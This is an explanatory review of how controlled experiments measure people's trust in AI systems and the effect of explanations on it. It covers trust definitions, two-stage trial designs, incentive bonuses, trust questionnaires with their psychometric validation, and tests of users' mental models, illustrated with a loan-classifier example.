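# How controlled experiments measure people's trust in AI systems and the effect of explanations on it

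## Trust, mental models and the design of a typical experiment

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into ways of showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. The need for it grew with machine learning, because a program that learns from examples may contain millions of numerical settings that no programmer chose, and nobody can work out the reasons for a decision by reading them. Researchers call such a program a black box.

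Explanations come in a few common forms. Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to predict which loan applicants will repay. A feature-based explanation lists the facts that most affected an applicant's result, such as existing debt. An example-based explanation shows similar past applicants. A counterfactual explanation gives a difference that would have changed the result, such as an income 4,000 dollars higher.

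Researchers can use computation to check an explanation's fidelity, which is how accurately it reflects what drove the system's output. They can also show the explanation to people and record whether they understand the system better, make better decisions or trust it more. Human-centered explainable AI focuses on these effects on people. Most of its founding experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used simple classifiers. Much of the later work uses chatbots but keeps methods from that period.

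In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) proposed the approach of that name. They argued that the phrase "explainable AI" doesn't specify who should be able to understand the explanation. The engineer who builds a self-driving car and the passenger who rides in it need different explanations. Their case study used an AI agent that plays *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They recorded 60 people thinking aloud as they played, then trained a neural network on the recordings to explain each of the agent's moves in a sentence, as if a human player were giving reasons. One version of the network received only the part of the screen that the agent used. Another, built to give more detail, received the whole screen, including information that played no role in the agent's choice. People who watched videos of the agent tended to prefer the detailed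 sentences, because these helped them form a stable picture of its behavior. People can therefore prefer an explanation that is less faithful to the system, and their satisfaction ratings will not reveal that it is less faithful.

Ehsan and Riedl asked designers to go beyond user tests and consider the values of users, their teams and their organizations. They also held that an explanation can succeed by making people skeptical. Controlled experiments study one part of this proposal, the effect of explanations on individuals, and mostly leave out the social setting.

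*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies from five years of leading conferences. It sorted the outcomes they measured into trust, understanding, usability, and the joint performance of person and AI. Trust was an outcome in 31 of the papers. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a system better, but the results were mixed when researchers tested that understanding. The effect of explanations on trust was unclear. This may be partly because some papers asked people how much they trusted the AI, while others counted how often people agreed with it and called the count "observed trust".

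### Trust and its neighbors

For example, a loan officer might decide on applications with advice from the bank's classifier. If she grants a loan on its advice and the borrower defaults, the bank loses money and holds her responsible.

Most researchers in this field borrow a definition of trust that is older than explainable AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery, defines trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent to help them reach their goals, even though the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable if the agent fails. The agent may be a person or a machine. For the loan officer, the goal is a sound loan book, the uncertainty is that the classifier may be wrong about any given applicant, and the vulnerability is what she stands to lose if it is. Self-reported trust is the attitude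 she states in a questionnaire or on a rating scale.

Trustworthiness is the classifier's actual ability to do what the officer trusts it to do, whatever she thinks of it. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, note that papers on explainable AI often blur trust and trustworthiness. They also distinguish actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, which a user infers from cues of varying quality, such as past results, the look of the interface or an explanation.

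The officer relies on the classifier when she follows its advice, and anyone with access to the records can count how often that happens. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the act, so other factors can affect whether one leads to the other. An officer with forty files due by five o'clock may accept advice that she does not trust. Another may trust the classifier but overrule it because she trusts her own judgment more. Counting how often officers follow recommendations is therefore no substitute for measuring trust, although trust and reliance tend to rise and fall together.

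In the simplest sense, reliance is appropriate when the officer follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Because nobody can know in advance which advice is wrong, decision theorists use a different standard, which is how often the officer should follow the advice to get the best expected result. Over-reliance and under-reliance are departures from whichever standard a study adopts. Lee and See give examples of both that predate the current wave of AI. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

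Calibration is how closely a person's trust in an AI matches its reliability. If the classifier is right on 80 applications in 100 and the officer believes it is right on 95, she overtrusts it. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Suppose officers rate their trust at 5.5 out of 7 when the classifier is right 90 percent of the time, and at 5.3 when it is right 60 percent of the time. Their resolution is poor because a large change in accuracy produces only a small change in trust.

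A mental model is a person's picture of how an AI works, what it will do and where it fails. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe accounts of trust in automation in which an operator needs an accurate mental model to understand and predict the system, and trust depends on that understanding. This is one reason to expect explanations to affect trust.

A mental model can also matter when overall accuracy is poor. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. In an invented example, the loan classifier is right for 80 percent of salaried applicants and 20 percent of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. An explanation that exposes this pattern leaves the accuracy at 50 percent, but the officer now knows when to follow the advice and has good reason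 to trust it for salaried applicants. A single question about how much she trusts "the system" would not capture the difference in her trust between the two groups.

### What has to be at stake

Few studies of trust define it. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, 2021) reviewed 83 papers with experiments on people who made decisions with AI support, and found a definition of trust in only 22. Drawing on those definitions and on the social sciences, they name three elements of trust that a study must account for: vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude.

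Vulnerability means that the outcome is uncertain and could be bad for the person. Without vulnerability, the attitude would be called confidence rather than trust. Positive expectations mean that the person thinks a bad outcome is unlikely. An officer who expects the classifier to be wrong but follows it because the bank requires her to is obeying, and should not be recorded as trusting it. Because trust is an attitude, it need not show in behavior, so a researcher who only watches what people do may miss it. The 83 papers contained eleven definitions of trust. All treated it as an attitude and eight referred to positive expectations, but only three mentioned vulnerability, which is also the hardest element to create in a laboratory.

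Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust requires vulnerability. In their view, the purpose of trust is to let a person anticipate the outcome of another party's behavior when there is a risk, meaning an undesirable event that the person considers possible but not certain. A participant who already knows the answer and does not depend on the AI faces no such risk from what it does, so her rating of how much she trusts it does not measure trust.

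They apply this to ERASER, a collection of seven text datasets that researchers use to test explanations of language models. Several of its tasks take a reader only a few seconds, and mistakes have no bad consequences for the reader. They judge that only two or three of the seven involve enough effort and risk for it to make sense to ask about trust. In one of these, the reader works out from a report of a clinical trial whether a treatment had an effect. They measure effort only roughly, by the length of the text, and they grant that an easy task may also call for trust if the stakes are high.

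Jacovi and colleagues' argument implies that nobody in the study reported in *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) was in a position to trust anything. Ashoori and Weisz paid 362 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a flat 1.25 dollars each to read two short scenarios, one about a prison sentence and one about a meal plan, and rate how trustworthy the decision process in each was. Participants recognized the difference in stakes, rating how stressful a bad outcome would be for the affected person at 6.3 out of 7 for the prison sentence and 3.7 for the meal plan. But the affected person was fictional, and participants received the same pay whatever they answered. Ashoori and Weisz explained that they chose this design because an attitude can concern a hypothetical situation. Their ratings are evidence of what people think makes a decision process deserve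 trust. For instance, participants rated descriptions of an interpretable model higher than descriptions of a black box.

### Warranted trust and the accuracy of the AI

Suppose the officer has something to lose and trusts the classifier. Whether her trust is useful to her depends on what caused it. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. They give the example of a polished interface, which doesn't make a model good but often accompanies a good one, because well-funded projects tend to have both. If the officer trusts the classifier because its screens look professional, her trust won't fall when its predictions get worse, as it would if she trusted it because of its results. Trust in a good classifier can therefore be unwarranted, in which case the officer is just lucky that the classifier she trusts is good.

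A single measurement of trust cannot show whether the trust is warranted, because that depends on what caused it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore suggest measuring trust, changing the model's real trustworthiness, and measuring trust again. They mention handicapping the model, improving its predictions, or replacing it with one that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. If T(a) is the average trust in an AI of accuracy a, the experiment measures the difference T(90%) − T(60%), which is zero when trust comes entirely from the interface.

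Accuracy is the natural thing to vary because researchers can control it exactly. Many experiments simulate the AI with a prepared list of right and wrong recommendations, so researchers can set its accuracy by editing the list. For 20 cases, 90 percent accuracy means 18 correct recommendations, and 60 percent means 12. Vereschak and colleagues advise against going much lower than 60 percent. Earlier studies put the threshold for studying trust at 60 to 70 percent, and below it an experiment is more likely to measure distrust.

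The test changes what counts as a good result for an explanation. Visser and colleagues argue that an explanation can reveal that an output is wrong, so they object to what they describe as a widespread assumption that explaining an AI raises trust in it. A useful explanation should lower trust in a poor classifier. An explanation that raises trust equally in a good and a bad classifier has the same effect as the polished interface.

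The test covers only trust in an AI's accuracy, and people may trust an AI for other things. Jacovi and colleagues use the term "contract" for the specific behavior that a user expects the AI to maintain, and they insist that researchers should specify which contract a study concerns. An officer may also expect the classifier to protect applicants' privacy or to treat them fairly, and a change in accuracy tests neither expectation. Participants must also be able to notice the change. If they never learn which recommendations were wrong, their trust may stay steady only because they lacked the information. Telling participants how accurate the AI is creates a different problem. In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023) had 146 people judge whether tweets were offensive, with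 advice from simulated AIs that were right 60 or 90 percent of the time. The screen also displayed an accuracy estimate that matched the condition. This did no harm to their main purpose, which was to study mouse movements. But in such a design, stated accuracy (the figure that people are told) and observed accuracy (what they can learn from the cases) change together, so a difference in trust could come from either.

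### Whether a ten-cent bonus is enough

Participants in a laboratory experiment can't lose their jobs over a bad loan. Experiments usually substitute a small payment for each correct decision, such as ten cents, which may not make participants vulnerable.

The chance of missing out on a ten-cent bonus arguably counts as a risk. Jacovi and colleagues define risk by two conditions: the person finds an outcome undesirable and believes it possible. They set no minimum amount, so someone who wants the ten cents and believes they might not get it meets both. Experimental economists pay participants by results for a similar reason. Vereschak and colleagues report that people who can earn money give better answers and guess less at random, except when the task is too complicated. Over 20 decisions, the bonus could also add up to two dollars, more than the entire fee in Ashoori and Weisz's study.

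A small bonus may give participants little reason to care whether they should trust the AI. Suppose a participant earns 10 cents for each correct decision on 20 loan applications. If she judges 70 percent correctly alone and the AI is right on 80 percent, she can expect 1.40 dollars by working alone and 1.60 by always following the AI. The difference is one cent per application, and she may reasonably prefer to finish early. Vereschak and colleagues warn that participants may disregard bonuses that are too small, while very large ones can put them under pressure and hurt their motivation. Participants also can't lose money when a study pays only bonuses, as did eight of the twelve studies in their review that used money. The other four combined bonuses with deductions.

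The first answer seems right about the definition and the second about how far the results generalize. A ten-cent bonus can create a situation in which trust is possible, but it gives little reason to think that a loan officer with her reputation at risk would behave the same way. Researchers can address this doubt by asking participants whether the money mattered to them, or by varying the amount to see whether trust and reliance change with it. Many studies have even lower stakes. Among the 65 quantitative studies that Vereschak and colleagues examined, only 20 had any real consequence for participants, such as money, waiting time or wasted effort. Most used virtual consequences, such as game points or a simulated car crash, which participants do not always find convincing. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

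### A two-stage trial from start to finish

In this field, a trial is one round of decision and advice, and an experiment consists of many trials. In a two-stage trial, the person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. An imaginary experiment on the loan classifier illustrates the design. It tests whether feature-based explanations change people's trust.

Participants first read instructions explaining that they will judge 20 past loan applications for which the bank knows the outcome, that an AI will advise them, and that each correct final answer earns ten cents. Positive expectations begin with what the instructions say about the AI. The researcher may state an accuracy figure, describe the AI as experienced, or say nothing and let participants find out how good it is. Some researchers instead make the first few recommendations error-free, since an early mistake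 can lower trust for the rest of the session. A short quiz then checks that participants understand the task, and a first questionnaire may record how much they trust the AI before using it.

The first loan application is from someone who earns 3,200 dollars a month, owes 14,000 and has held the same job for two years. The participant answers "will repay" and rates her confidence at 60 out of 100. She then sees the AI's advice, "will default". In the explanation condition, a bar chart beside the advice shows that the applicant's debt influenced it most. She can keep or change her answer, and her final answer counts toward the bonus. The computer records both answers, the advice and the time she took.

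The first answer distinguishes this design. It lets the researcher look at the trials in which the participant initially disagreed with the AI and see whether she changed her answer. Without it, a final answer that matches the advice is hard to interpret, because the participant may have held that opinion anyway. Vereschak and colleagues call following the advice "compliance" and asking for advice "reliance", so readers who compare papers need to check how each one uses these terms.

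The two-stage design sacrifices some realism. People at work seldom write down a decision before they receive a recommendation, and in all seven papers in the review that tested working prototypes, the advice appeared immediately. Participants who have already given an answer may also be inclined to defend it. Only 14 of the studies used two stages, while 46 simply showed the advice and let people accept or reject it.

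After her final answer, the participant may learn that the applicant defaulted. This feedback shows her the AI's observed accuracy, and 60 percent of the quantitative studies gave it immediately. Real loans take months or years to go bad, so immediate feedback lets participants calibrate their trust in a way that loan officers cannot. These experiments' results may therefore be too optimistic about how well people learn when to rely on an AI. Leaving out feedback creates the opposite problem, because participants can then check the advice only against their own knowledge.

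Participants repeat this process for all twenty applications. The researcher has to decide when to ask about trust. A rating after every trial can show which error made trust fall, but it lengthens the session and keeps drawing participants' attention to trust. A single questionnaire at the end is less intrusive, but an error in the last few trials can influence the answers too much. The review found that the single questionnaire was the most common choice.

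The exit survey usually includes the main trust questionnaire and asks the participant how the AI seemed to work, what experience she has with lending and with AI, and whether she took the bonus seriously. The researcher then pays her and, if the AI's outputs came from a prepared list, tells her so.

### Assigning people to conditions

To learn what the explanation did, researchers need to know how the same people would have responded without it. They can't observe that directly, so the standard substitute is random assignment, in which a computer decides by chance who sees explanations. People differ in their experience with money, their patience and their general attitude to machines, but chance spreads these differences across the groups. Researchers can then attribute a gap in average trust to the explanation if it is too large to be an accident. If participants chose for themselves,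 those who already liked the AI might choose differently from those who did not.

In a between-participants design (many papers write "between-subjects"), each person experiences only one condition. Rong and colleagues found this design in slightly more than 55 percent of user studies. It prevents one condition from affecting a person's responses in another, but it needs many people. In a within-participants design, which about 30 percent of the studies used, each person goes through every condition, so researchers can compare the same person's responses across conditions. In the within-participants experiment by Dechant and colleagues, everyone advised by the 60 percent AI also worked with the 90 percent AI, in random order.

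A within-participants design can need far fewer people. Suppose trust ratings have a standard deviation of σ and n people rate each condition. The standard error of the difference between two conditions, which measures how much it is likely to vary by chance, is σ√(2/n) when different people rate each condition. When the same people rate both, it is σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n), where ρ is the correlation between a person's two ratings. With a correlation of 0.6, a within-participants study with 25 people is as precise as a between-participants study with 125 people in total. This is why researchers often use within-participants designs to study doctors and other specialists, who are hard to recruit. Rong and colleagues mention one such study with fourteen medical professionals and another with five radiologists.

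The drawback is that people's experience in one condition can affect how they respond in the next. Someone who has just noticed a poor AI make eight mistakes may distrust the good one that follows, and someone who has seen explanations may look for similar reasons when the AI no longer gives any. Randomizing the order balances these effects across conditions but doesn't remove them. Some researchers also separate the sessions by several days. The remaining 15 percent or so of studies mix the two designs, for example by giving explanations to only one group while showing every participant several levels of accuracy.

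Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it does not prevent false positives when researchers test many measures. A trust experiment can produce several questionnaire scores, rates of agreement and switching, and response times. If explanations have no effect and a researcher tests five independent measures, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated document in a public registry before collecting data. The document states their hypotheses, the number of participants, the main measure, the statistical tests and the rules for excluding people. Researchers may still explore the data afterward, but readers can tell which analyses they had planned.

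Exclusion rules deserve as much attention as the hypotheses. Ashoori and Weisz asked participants four questions to check that they had read the scenarios. Only about 69 percent answered all four correctly, so the researchers required at least three correct answers to avoid discarding a large share of the responses. They removed 42 people and kept 320. The choice was sensible and they reported it, but they made it after seeing the responses. If they had preregistered the rule, readers would not have to wonder whether the results depended on the choice of threshold.

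## Questionnaires that ask people how much they trust an AI

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. A typical questionnaire is a list of statements, called items. Participants rate their agreement with each item on a five- or seven-point scale, and the researcher averages each participant's ratings into a score.

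### The main questionnaires

To measure trust, AI researchers most often use a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about "the system" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable". Jian, Bisantz and Drury meant the questionnaire for automation in general, at a time when the typical examples were aircraft systems and cruise control.

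In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) describe how they built their trust questionnaire from people's judgments of words. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped them choose 96 words. Then 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and 30 people judged how similar 30 of the words were to each other. The researchers grouped similar words and wrote an item for each group. For example, "cruel" and "harm" became an item about harmful outcomes. Nobody rated an actual machine, and the researchers called the questionnaire a proposed scale that still needed validation. The expert reviewers of the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, found it unclear whether anyone had tested the finished items.

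Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, also from 2000, covers both cognitive trust in a computer, meaning what people think of its abilities, and affective trust, meaning how they feel about it. According to the summary in Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, feelings are the stronger indicator of trust, and nobody had yet reported a full validation of the questionnaire.

Körber presented a questionnaire about trust in automation in 2018 and tested it on automated driving. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists its 19 items. Some are directly about trust ("I trust the system"), but others are about possible reasons for trust ("The developers take my well-being seriously") or past experience ("I have already used similar systems"). Averaging all 19 would mix trust with these other things, but Körber sorted the items into six separate scales, including competence,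 predictability and familiarity.

In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) compiled eight trust items for AI systems that explain themselves, along with measures of how well people understand such systems. They took most of the items from older questionnaires, such as "I am wary of the [tool]" from Jian and colleagues and "I like using the system for decision making" from Madsen and Gregor. People rate their agreement with each item on a five-point scale. One item includes "I can count on it to be correct all the time". A loan officer with well-calibrated trust in a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time should disagree with that, so the highest possible score on this scale would indicate overtrust.

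The quickest method is a single rating, such as "How much do you trust this AI, from 1 to 10?" It interrupts people so little that a researcher can repeat it after every loan application. But there are no other answers to offset a careless one, and each participant decides what "trust" means. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that researchers often use a single question or a homemade questionnaire that appears in only one study, which makes results hard to compare. Single questions can still be useful. *Can we assess attitudes toward AI with single items?* found that two such questions correlated moderately to strongly with two full questionnaires in samples of 151 and 386 German speakers, although these measured general attitudes to AI, not trust in a particular system.

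### Reliability, validity and factor analysis

Psychometrics, the science of measuring people with tests and questionnaires, offers ways to check whether a score means anything.

A questionnaire is reliable if its results are consistent. An officer whose opinion of the classifier hasn't changed should get about the same score next week, and items meant to measure the same attitude should produce similar answers. Cronbach's alpha measures agreement among items. For k items with an average correlation of r, it is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.6, alpha is 0.82 for three items and 0.95 for twelve, because careless answers cancel out over a longer list. Researchers usually regard values above 0.8 as good.

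Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Five items about how professional the classifier's screens look could have a very high alpha without measuring trust. Researchers check validity by testing whether people give a good AI higher scores than a bad one (criterion validity), whether the scores correlate with measures of similar attitudes (convergent validity), and whether they correlate less with measures of different attitudes (divergent validity).

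Factor analysis estimates how many different things a questionnaire measures. If people who call a system dependable also tend to call it reliable, a single underlying attitude, or factor, may explain both answers. Each item has a loading, which in the simplest case is its correlation with the factor. If two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor, and nothing else links them, their answers should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. For a twelve-item questionnaire, the researcher compares the predicted and observed correlations for all 66 pairs of items. Large gaps mean that the single-factor model is wrong, perhaps because the items fall into two groups that each need their own factor. Exploratory factor analysis finds the groups from the data, while confirmatory factor analysis tests how well groups the researcher specified in advance fit the data.

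A high alpha does not prove that there is only one factor. Suppose a questionnaire has seven trust items and five reverse-scored distrust items. Items within each group correlate with each other at 0.7, and items from different groups correlate at 0.45. The average correlation is about 0.57 and alpha for all twelve items is 0.94, even though the items clearly form two groups.

### A validation with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI

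Scharowski and colleagues were the first to thoroughly test the 12-item trust questionnaire by Jian and colleagues for use with AI. They preregistered the experiment, recruited 1,500 people in the United States through the online research platform Prolific, and kept 1,485 after removing unusable responses. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car. One of the two AIs, chosen at random, behaved well, and the other behaved badly.

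The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The bad one gave wrong answers, such as saying that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants rated the AI on the 12 items, with "AI" in place of "system". They also completed questionnaires on situational trust (trust in the specific circumstances) and on their emotions, and rated how risky the scene was. This produced 2,970 sets of answers.

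| Video | Trust (1–7) | Distrust (1–7) | Risk (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 | 8 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 | 46 |
| Car, safe drive | 4.10 | 2.90 | 39 |
| Car, pedestrian at crosswalk | 2.06 | 4.95 | 89 |

Whether the AI behaved well or badly accounted for 45 percent of the variation in trust scores and 41 percent of the variation in distrust scores. Whether it was a car or a chatbot made almost no difference. Alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items.

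Two factors fit the data better than one on all three measures the researchers used. SRMR, which is roughly the typical gap between predicted and observed correlations, should be at most 0.08. It was 0.085 with one factor and 0.051 with two. CFI, which shows how far a model improves on the assumption that the items are unrelated, should be at least 0.95. It rose from 0.887 to 0.952. RMSEA, which measures misfit with an allowance for the model's complexity, should be below 0.06. It fell from 0.157 to 0.103, so the two-factor model still missed this cutoff.

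Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because ratings of the two correlated at about −0.95. But they calculated that correlation across words, so it shows that the words people associate with trust, such as "honesty", are ones they don't associate with distrust. It doesn't rule out that a person can trust a machine in some ways and distrust it in others. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 across people's ratings of actual AI behavior. Much of that comes from combining ratings of good and bad AI, since nearly everyone trusts the good AI more and distrusts it less. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.5 among people who watched the same video.

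The correlations with emotions also suggest that distrust is more than the reverse of trust. Trust correlated at 0.41 with positive emotions and −0.32 with negative ones. Distrust correlated at −0.17 with positive emotions and 0.46 with negative ones, whereas an exact reverse of trust would have correlated at −0.41 and 0.32. Distrust was therefore more closely related to negative emotions than to a lack of positive ones.

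The two factors may reflect only how the items are worded, because all five distrust items are worded negatively and all seven trust items positively. Some people misread negative statements, and others tend to agree with whatever they read. Either tendency can split the items into two groups even if trust and distrust are a single attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this and note that such wording has distorted usability questionnaires, but they defend the distinction mainly on theoretical grounds. The participants also completed the questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues, and Scharowski reports that a single factor mostly fit those answers. This doesn't settle whether distrust is separate from trust, because only one of that questionnaire's eight items is negative, and one item can't reveal a separate factor.

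### Two people with the same average

Combining the two factors into a single score loses information, whatever their source. To calculate that score from the 12 items, researchers first reverse the distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, so that a 6 becomes a 2. If T is a person's average on the seven trust items and D is their average on the five distrust items, the combined score is (7T + 5(8 − D)) / 12.

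Two loan officers with different views of a classifier can get the same combined score. The first has used the classifier for a year and knows that it is good with salaried applicants and poor with self-employed ones. She answers 6 to every item, so T and D are both 6, and her combined score is (42 + 10) / 12 = 4.33. The second started this morning and has seen little reason for either trust or distrust. His T is 3 and his D is 1.8, so his combined score is (21 + 31) / 12 = 4.33.

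The second officer needs experience with the classifier, while the first may already know when to follow it. A combined score would also hide the effect of an explanation that raised both trust and distrust by showing people what the classifier does well and badly. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the trust items and the distrust items separately, without reversing any answers. Researchers still can't tell from the two scores which applicants the first officer trusts the classifier with.

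### What can distort the answers

The first officer's answers could also have come from someone who ticked 6 for every item to finish quickly. To catch such people, Scharowski and colleagues included two items that told participants which answer to choose. A person who reads the instructions but tends to agree with statements would still pass this check.

The tendency to agree with statements matters more when most items are positive. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original questionnaire by Jian and colleagues is skewed toward positive ratings. In the questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues, seven of the eight items are positive, so someone who answers "I agree somewhat" to all of them scores 3.75 out of 5 after the negative item is reversed. A score above the midpoint of 3 is therefore weak evidence that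 people trust an AI. If the bias is the same in two randomized groups, though, it cancels out when researchers compare them.

Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Psychologists call the cues that allow such guesses demand characteristics. They are hard to avoid when the same person rates an AI before and after an obvious change. In one experiment that Scharowski describes, 302 people in Switzerland rated their trust in AI for tasks such as medical diagnosis, learned about a certification label for trustworthy AI, and then rated the same tasks for an AI with the label. Trust in high-stakes uses rose from 49 to 58 out of 100. The label may well have reassured them, but the purpose of the second rating was easy to guess. Showing each person only one version would make it harder to guess.

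Many participants rate systems they have barely used or have only seen in a video. The questionnaire of Jian and colleagues has no "don't know" option, so someone with no opinion on "The system has integrity" must still choose a number. Its trust items also include "I am familiar with the system", although a person can become familiar with a system without trusting it more. Changing only this answer from 1 to 7 raises the average of the seven trust items by 0.86 points. In an earlier analysis of the validation data, Scharowski suggested dropping the item, but the later paper kept it.

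Even small changes in wording may affect the answers. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items they borrow, and few researchers check whether the altered version still works.

### Newer and shorter questionnaires

McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also tested the 12 items and cut them to three, about whether the person is confident in the AI, considers it reliable and can trust it. They ran four experiments, two with 270 people each and two with about 180 each. Participants read a short description of an AI, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. In two experiments the researchers varied how well the AI performed, and in the other two they varied how honestly or fairly it treated the user. Both the 12-item and three-item versions detected large differences in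 trust. Scores were mostly unrelated to a general tendency to trust other people, but people who tend to trust machines usually gave higher scores.

McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they judged a single score acceptable because the 12 items together had a high alpha. That argument is weak, since two distinct groups of items can produce the same alpha. Their results show that a single score is adequate for detecting a large change in an AI's quality, but it is less suitable for finding out whether an explanation increased trust or reduced distrust. Researchers can't use the short version to distinguish these effects, because its three items all come from the trust group. Its advantage is that they can use it repeatedly during a session. It has spread quickly, and a Greek study, *Artificial Intelligence Attitude Scale (2026)*, already uses it as a benchmark for another questionnaire.

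Researchers have also written trust questionnaires for chatbots, with differing results on how many factors make up trust. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models (2025)* separates a cognitive from an affective factor, much as Madsen and Gregor did. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI (2025)* has four factors: affective trust, competence, benevolence with integrity, and perceived risk. The five items in *Human Trust in AI Search (2025)* fit a single factor. These results needn't conflict, because factor analysis can only find differences among the items in the questionnaire.

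Researchers sometimes also have to judge how many factors a questionnaire measures. *The persuasive power of large language models (2026)* used an 11-item questionnaire whose theory distinguishes competence, benevolence and integrity. Models with two and three factors fit almost equally well, but benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97. The researchers concluded that participants hardly distinguished the two, so they used two factors. Such a check takes little effort and is more informative than citing an earlier validation of the questionnaire in a different setting.

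### What a difference in ratings means

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to see loan advice with or without explanations, and the average trust rating is 4.6 with explanations and 4.1 without. Unless the gap is due to chance, the explanations changed people's reported trust. That result may be useful in itself to a bank that wants to know how staff will receive a new system.

People who report more trust in an AI may not follow its advice more often. In the experiments by McGrath and colleagues, trust scores strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the AI's recommendation. But participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting, about an AI they had only read about, and people who want to appear consistent will match their answers. McGrath and colleagues call for tests that measure actual behavior. In a driving simulator, ratings on Körber's questionnaire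 did predict how much people relied on an automated car, but in other experiments ratings and behavior did not match.

A rating also can't show whether the trust is warranted. A score of 4.6 could be too high for a classifier that is right 60 percent of the time and too low for one that is right 95 percent of the time. Researchers can test this only by changing how trustworthy the AI is. In the validation by Scharowski and colleagues, trust ratings for the chatbot were more than two and a half points lower when its answers were wrong. But anyone can tell that an answer calling the sky brown is wrong, whereas a wrong prediction about a borrower looks the same as a right one until the loan goes bad.

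## Tests of what people understand about an AI

A loan officer needs an accurate mental model of the classifier to catch a wrong prediction before the loan goes bad. In a review for the explainable AI program at DARPA, a US military research agency, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) argue that an explanation should persuade people only by helping them understand how an AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safeguards surround it. A trust questionnaire doesn't measure this understanding, so researchers test it separately by asking people to describe the AI or predict what it will do.

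### Asking people to describe the AI

People form most of their mental models from experience, as Schrills and Franke (2020) point out in *How to Answer Why*, so researchers can't assume that participants have absorbed the explanation on the screen. They say that how to survey these models validly is a key question for human-centered AI. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) lists methods for studying mental models, drawn from psychology and from research on teaching and expert systems.

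In a think-aloud task, the officer says what she is thinking while she works through applications. This records her reasoning as it happens, including misreadings that the researcher didn't expect. But it misses anything she does without putting it into words, and talking may make her more careful than usual. Alternatively, she can work in silence and then explain her decisions while watching a recording of the session. This doesn't disturb the task, but she may give reasons that only occur to her afterward.

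In a structured interview, the researcher asks a participant set questions, such as what the classifier would do with an applicant who has no debts. Her answers can reveal parts of her mental model that she wouldn't mention unprompted. The questions can also change what she believes, since someone who hears "Does it consider age?" may start to think that it does. In a diagramming task, she draws the facts she thinks the classifier uses and connects them with arrows. The drawing shows how she thinks the facts affect the prediction, but an arrow from "debt" to "will default" doesn't show how much debt she thinks would lead the classifier to predict a default.

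In the cheapest method for large online studies, participants write a few sentences describing the AI's rule, and the researcher compares their descriptions with the real rule. Short answers are hard to grade, because a participant who writes only "debt" may know the exact threshold or may just have noticed the word on the screen. People can also follow a pattern they can't describe, which is the main reason to test their predictions too.

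### Knowing how an AI works and knowing when it errs

Suppose the officer knows that the classifier predicts default whenever debt exceeds half of annual income. She can work out its answer for any applicant, but she may not realize that it is often wrong about young doctors, whose incomes will soon rise. A colleague who has no idea how the classifier works may have noticed these mistakes, and would then be better able to decide when to overrule it.

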